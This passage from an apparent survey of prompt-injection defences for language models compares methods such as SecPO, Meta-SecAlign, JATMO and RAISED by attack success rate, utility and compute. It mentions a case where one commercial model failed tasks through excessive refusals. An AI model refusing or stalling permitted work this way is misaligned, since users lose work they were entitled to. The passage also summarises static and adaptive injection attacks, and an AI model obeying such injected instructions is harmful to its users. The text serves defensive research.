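| Model's own tasks, with steering | DPO | 82.2% | 55.6% |
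| Model's own tasks, with steering | Self-distillation | 83.5% | 60.0% |

On AgentDyn, replacing the DPO loss with self-distillation gained 4 to 7 points, and so did replacing the existing training dataset with steered tasks that the model wrote itself. Having the model write its own tasks helped little without the steering. Developers could therefore recover some lost utility just by adding examples in which the right action is to follow a tool's directions.

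Longer training can make a model more robust but less accurate. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the length of Meta-SecAlign training on Nemotron, the model's ASR fell from 4.0% to 0.7% on AgentDojo and from 7.8% to 3.0% on AgentDyn. Its MMLU score also fell, from 48.3% to 42.8%, and its score on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Its score on HumanEval, another Python test, stayed at about 86%, so the model may have stopped producing answers in the form MBPP requires rather than lost the ability to program.

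### Refusals in commercial models

Chen and colleagues also ran two commercial models on AgentDyn. Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The researchers inspected the runs and attributed much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals. They point out that even Qwen3.6-27B with no defence completed more tasks than Opus (71.7%).

These percentages correspond to 42, 50 and 43 of the 60 tasks, so Opus and Qwen differ by one task. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen runs from 58.6% to 82.5%. The eight-task gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of a real difference, but chance could explain part of it.

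DTaP provides stronger evidence because it has 1,838 cases. Attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Opus and 20.8% against GPT-5.5, while the two models completed 58.2% and 71.2% of the users' tasks under attack. The SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 74.5% of the tasks, more than either commercial model, and attacks against it succeeded 7.6% of the time. Across these three models, greater security therefore didn't always come with lower usefulness. Differences in the agent software may have affected these figures, since GPT-5.5 and Qwen ran in different systems.

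AgentDojo wouldn't have revealed the difference between the commercial models. Both completed 93.8% of its tasks, and its static attacks never succeeded against either.

Some tasks may also go unfinished because the agent is cautious. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so they added an instruction to proceed without it. An agent that still asks before transferring a code repository to someone else fails the test, but many users would want it to ask.

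### Are better models easier to inject?

*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) tests JATMO, a defence that takes a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions and fine-tunes it for one task. Such a model should treat everything it reads as data. The drawback is that it can do only that task.

Here the task was to summarise three reviews of beauty products. Suri and McCrae trained three models this way and also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions, for comparison. Each injection was an instruction to add a particular word to the summary or to reveal the date, and there were 72 of each kind. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

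| Model | ROUGE-L | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, JATMO | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, JATMO | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, JATMO | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100.0% |

Injections succeeded more often against models that wrote better summaries. Suri and McCrae conclude that models better at following instructions are also better at following malicious ones.

Four models are too few to establish this. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, which probably inflated its own score, and it was the only model already trained to follow instructions. Among the other three, the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six. The study also compares different models rather than the same model before and after a defence, so it doesn't show that making a model more robust would make its summaries worse.

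### Computation

The compute needed for training varies widely. For RAISED, recording the frozen copy's probabilities on 10,000 examples took less than an hour with eight parallel workers and about 15 GB of storage. SecPO's search for stronger injections took about 4.6 million attempts, and the full run on Llama 3.1 8B used 288 GPU-hours, plus calls to commercial models. Training the much larger Qwen3.6-27B on the same injections took only 56 GPU-hours.

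SecPO adds no model calls after training, whereas averaging over ten copies of a prompt multiplies the computation needed for every request. Chen and colleagues ran a compressed version of their 27-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, and static attacks on AgentDojo still never succeeded.

Robustness also makes attacks more expensive. In the adaptive AgentDojo test, the average successful attack on Qwen3.6-27B cost $0.88 with no defence, $5.92 with Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 with SecPO. The SecPO average comes from only seven successes, with a median cost of $13.20.

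### The costs side by side

The table gives one result for each main method, showing the figures before and after the defence.

| Method and model | ASR | Accuracy or utility | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JacHess, Llama 2 7B | Not measured | 86.8% → 89.5% (GLUE) | None |
| Lipschitz limit below 10, 145M model | Not measured | 39.4% → 21.2% (next token) | None |
| SmoothLLM, Vicuna 13B | 94% → 7% | 61.5% → 27.8% (AlpacaEval) | GCG jailbreak |
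| Embedding training between sentences, ten steps, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% → 2.2% | 46.5% → 25.9% (MMLU-Pro) | Static injection |
| ACT, Qwen3 8B | 96.3% → 59.3% | 80.3% → 76.8% (MMLU) | Adaptive injection, trained attacker |
| BCT, Qwen3 8B | 96.3% → 94.4% | 80.3% → 78.9% (MMLU) | Adaptive injection, trained attacker |
| Meta-SecAlign, Qwen3.6-27B | 100% → 93.7% | 88.9% → 88.4% (six tests) | Adaptive injection, genetic search |
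| SecPO with stronger injections, Qwen3.6-27B | 100% → 13.3% | 88.9% → 89.1% (six tests) | Adaptive injection, genetic search |
| RAISED, Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% → 1.0% | 84.5% → 83.5% (AgentDojo) | Static injection |

Only two pairs of rows are directly comparable, ACT with BCT and Meta-SecAlign with SecPO, because the rows in each pair share a model, a type of attack and a measure of accuracy. The JacHess and Lipschitz rows give the effect on accuracy without measuring protection, and the SmoothLLM row concerns jailbreaks. The embedding training and RAISED rows come from static attacks, so RAISED's 1.0% doesn't mean that it protects better than SecPO, whose 13.3% comes from an adaptive attack.
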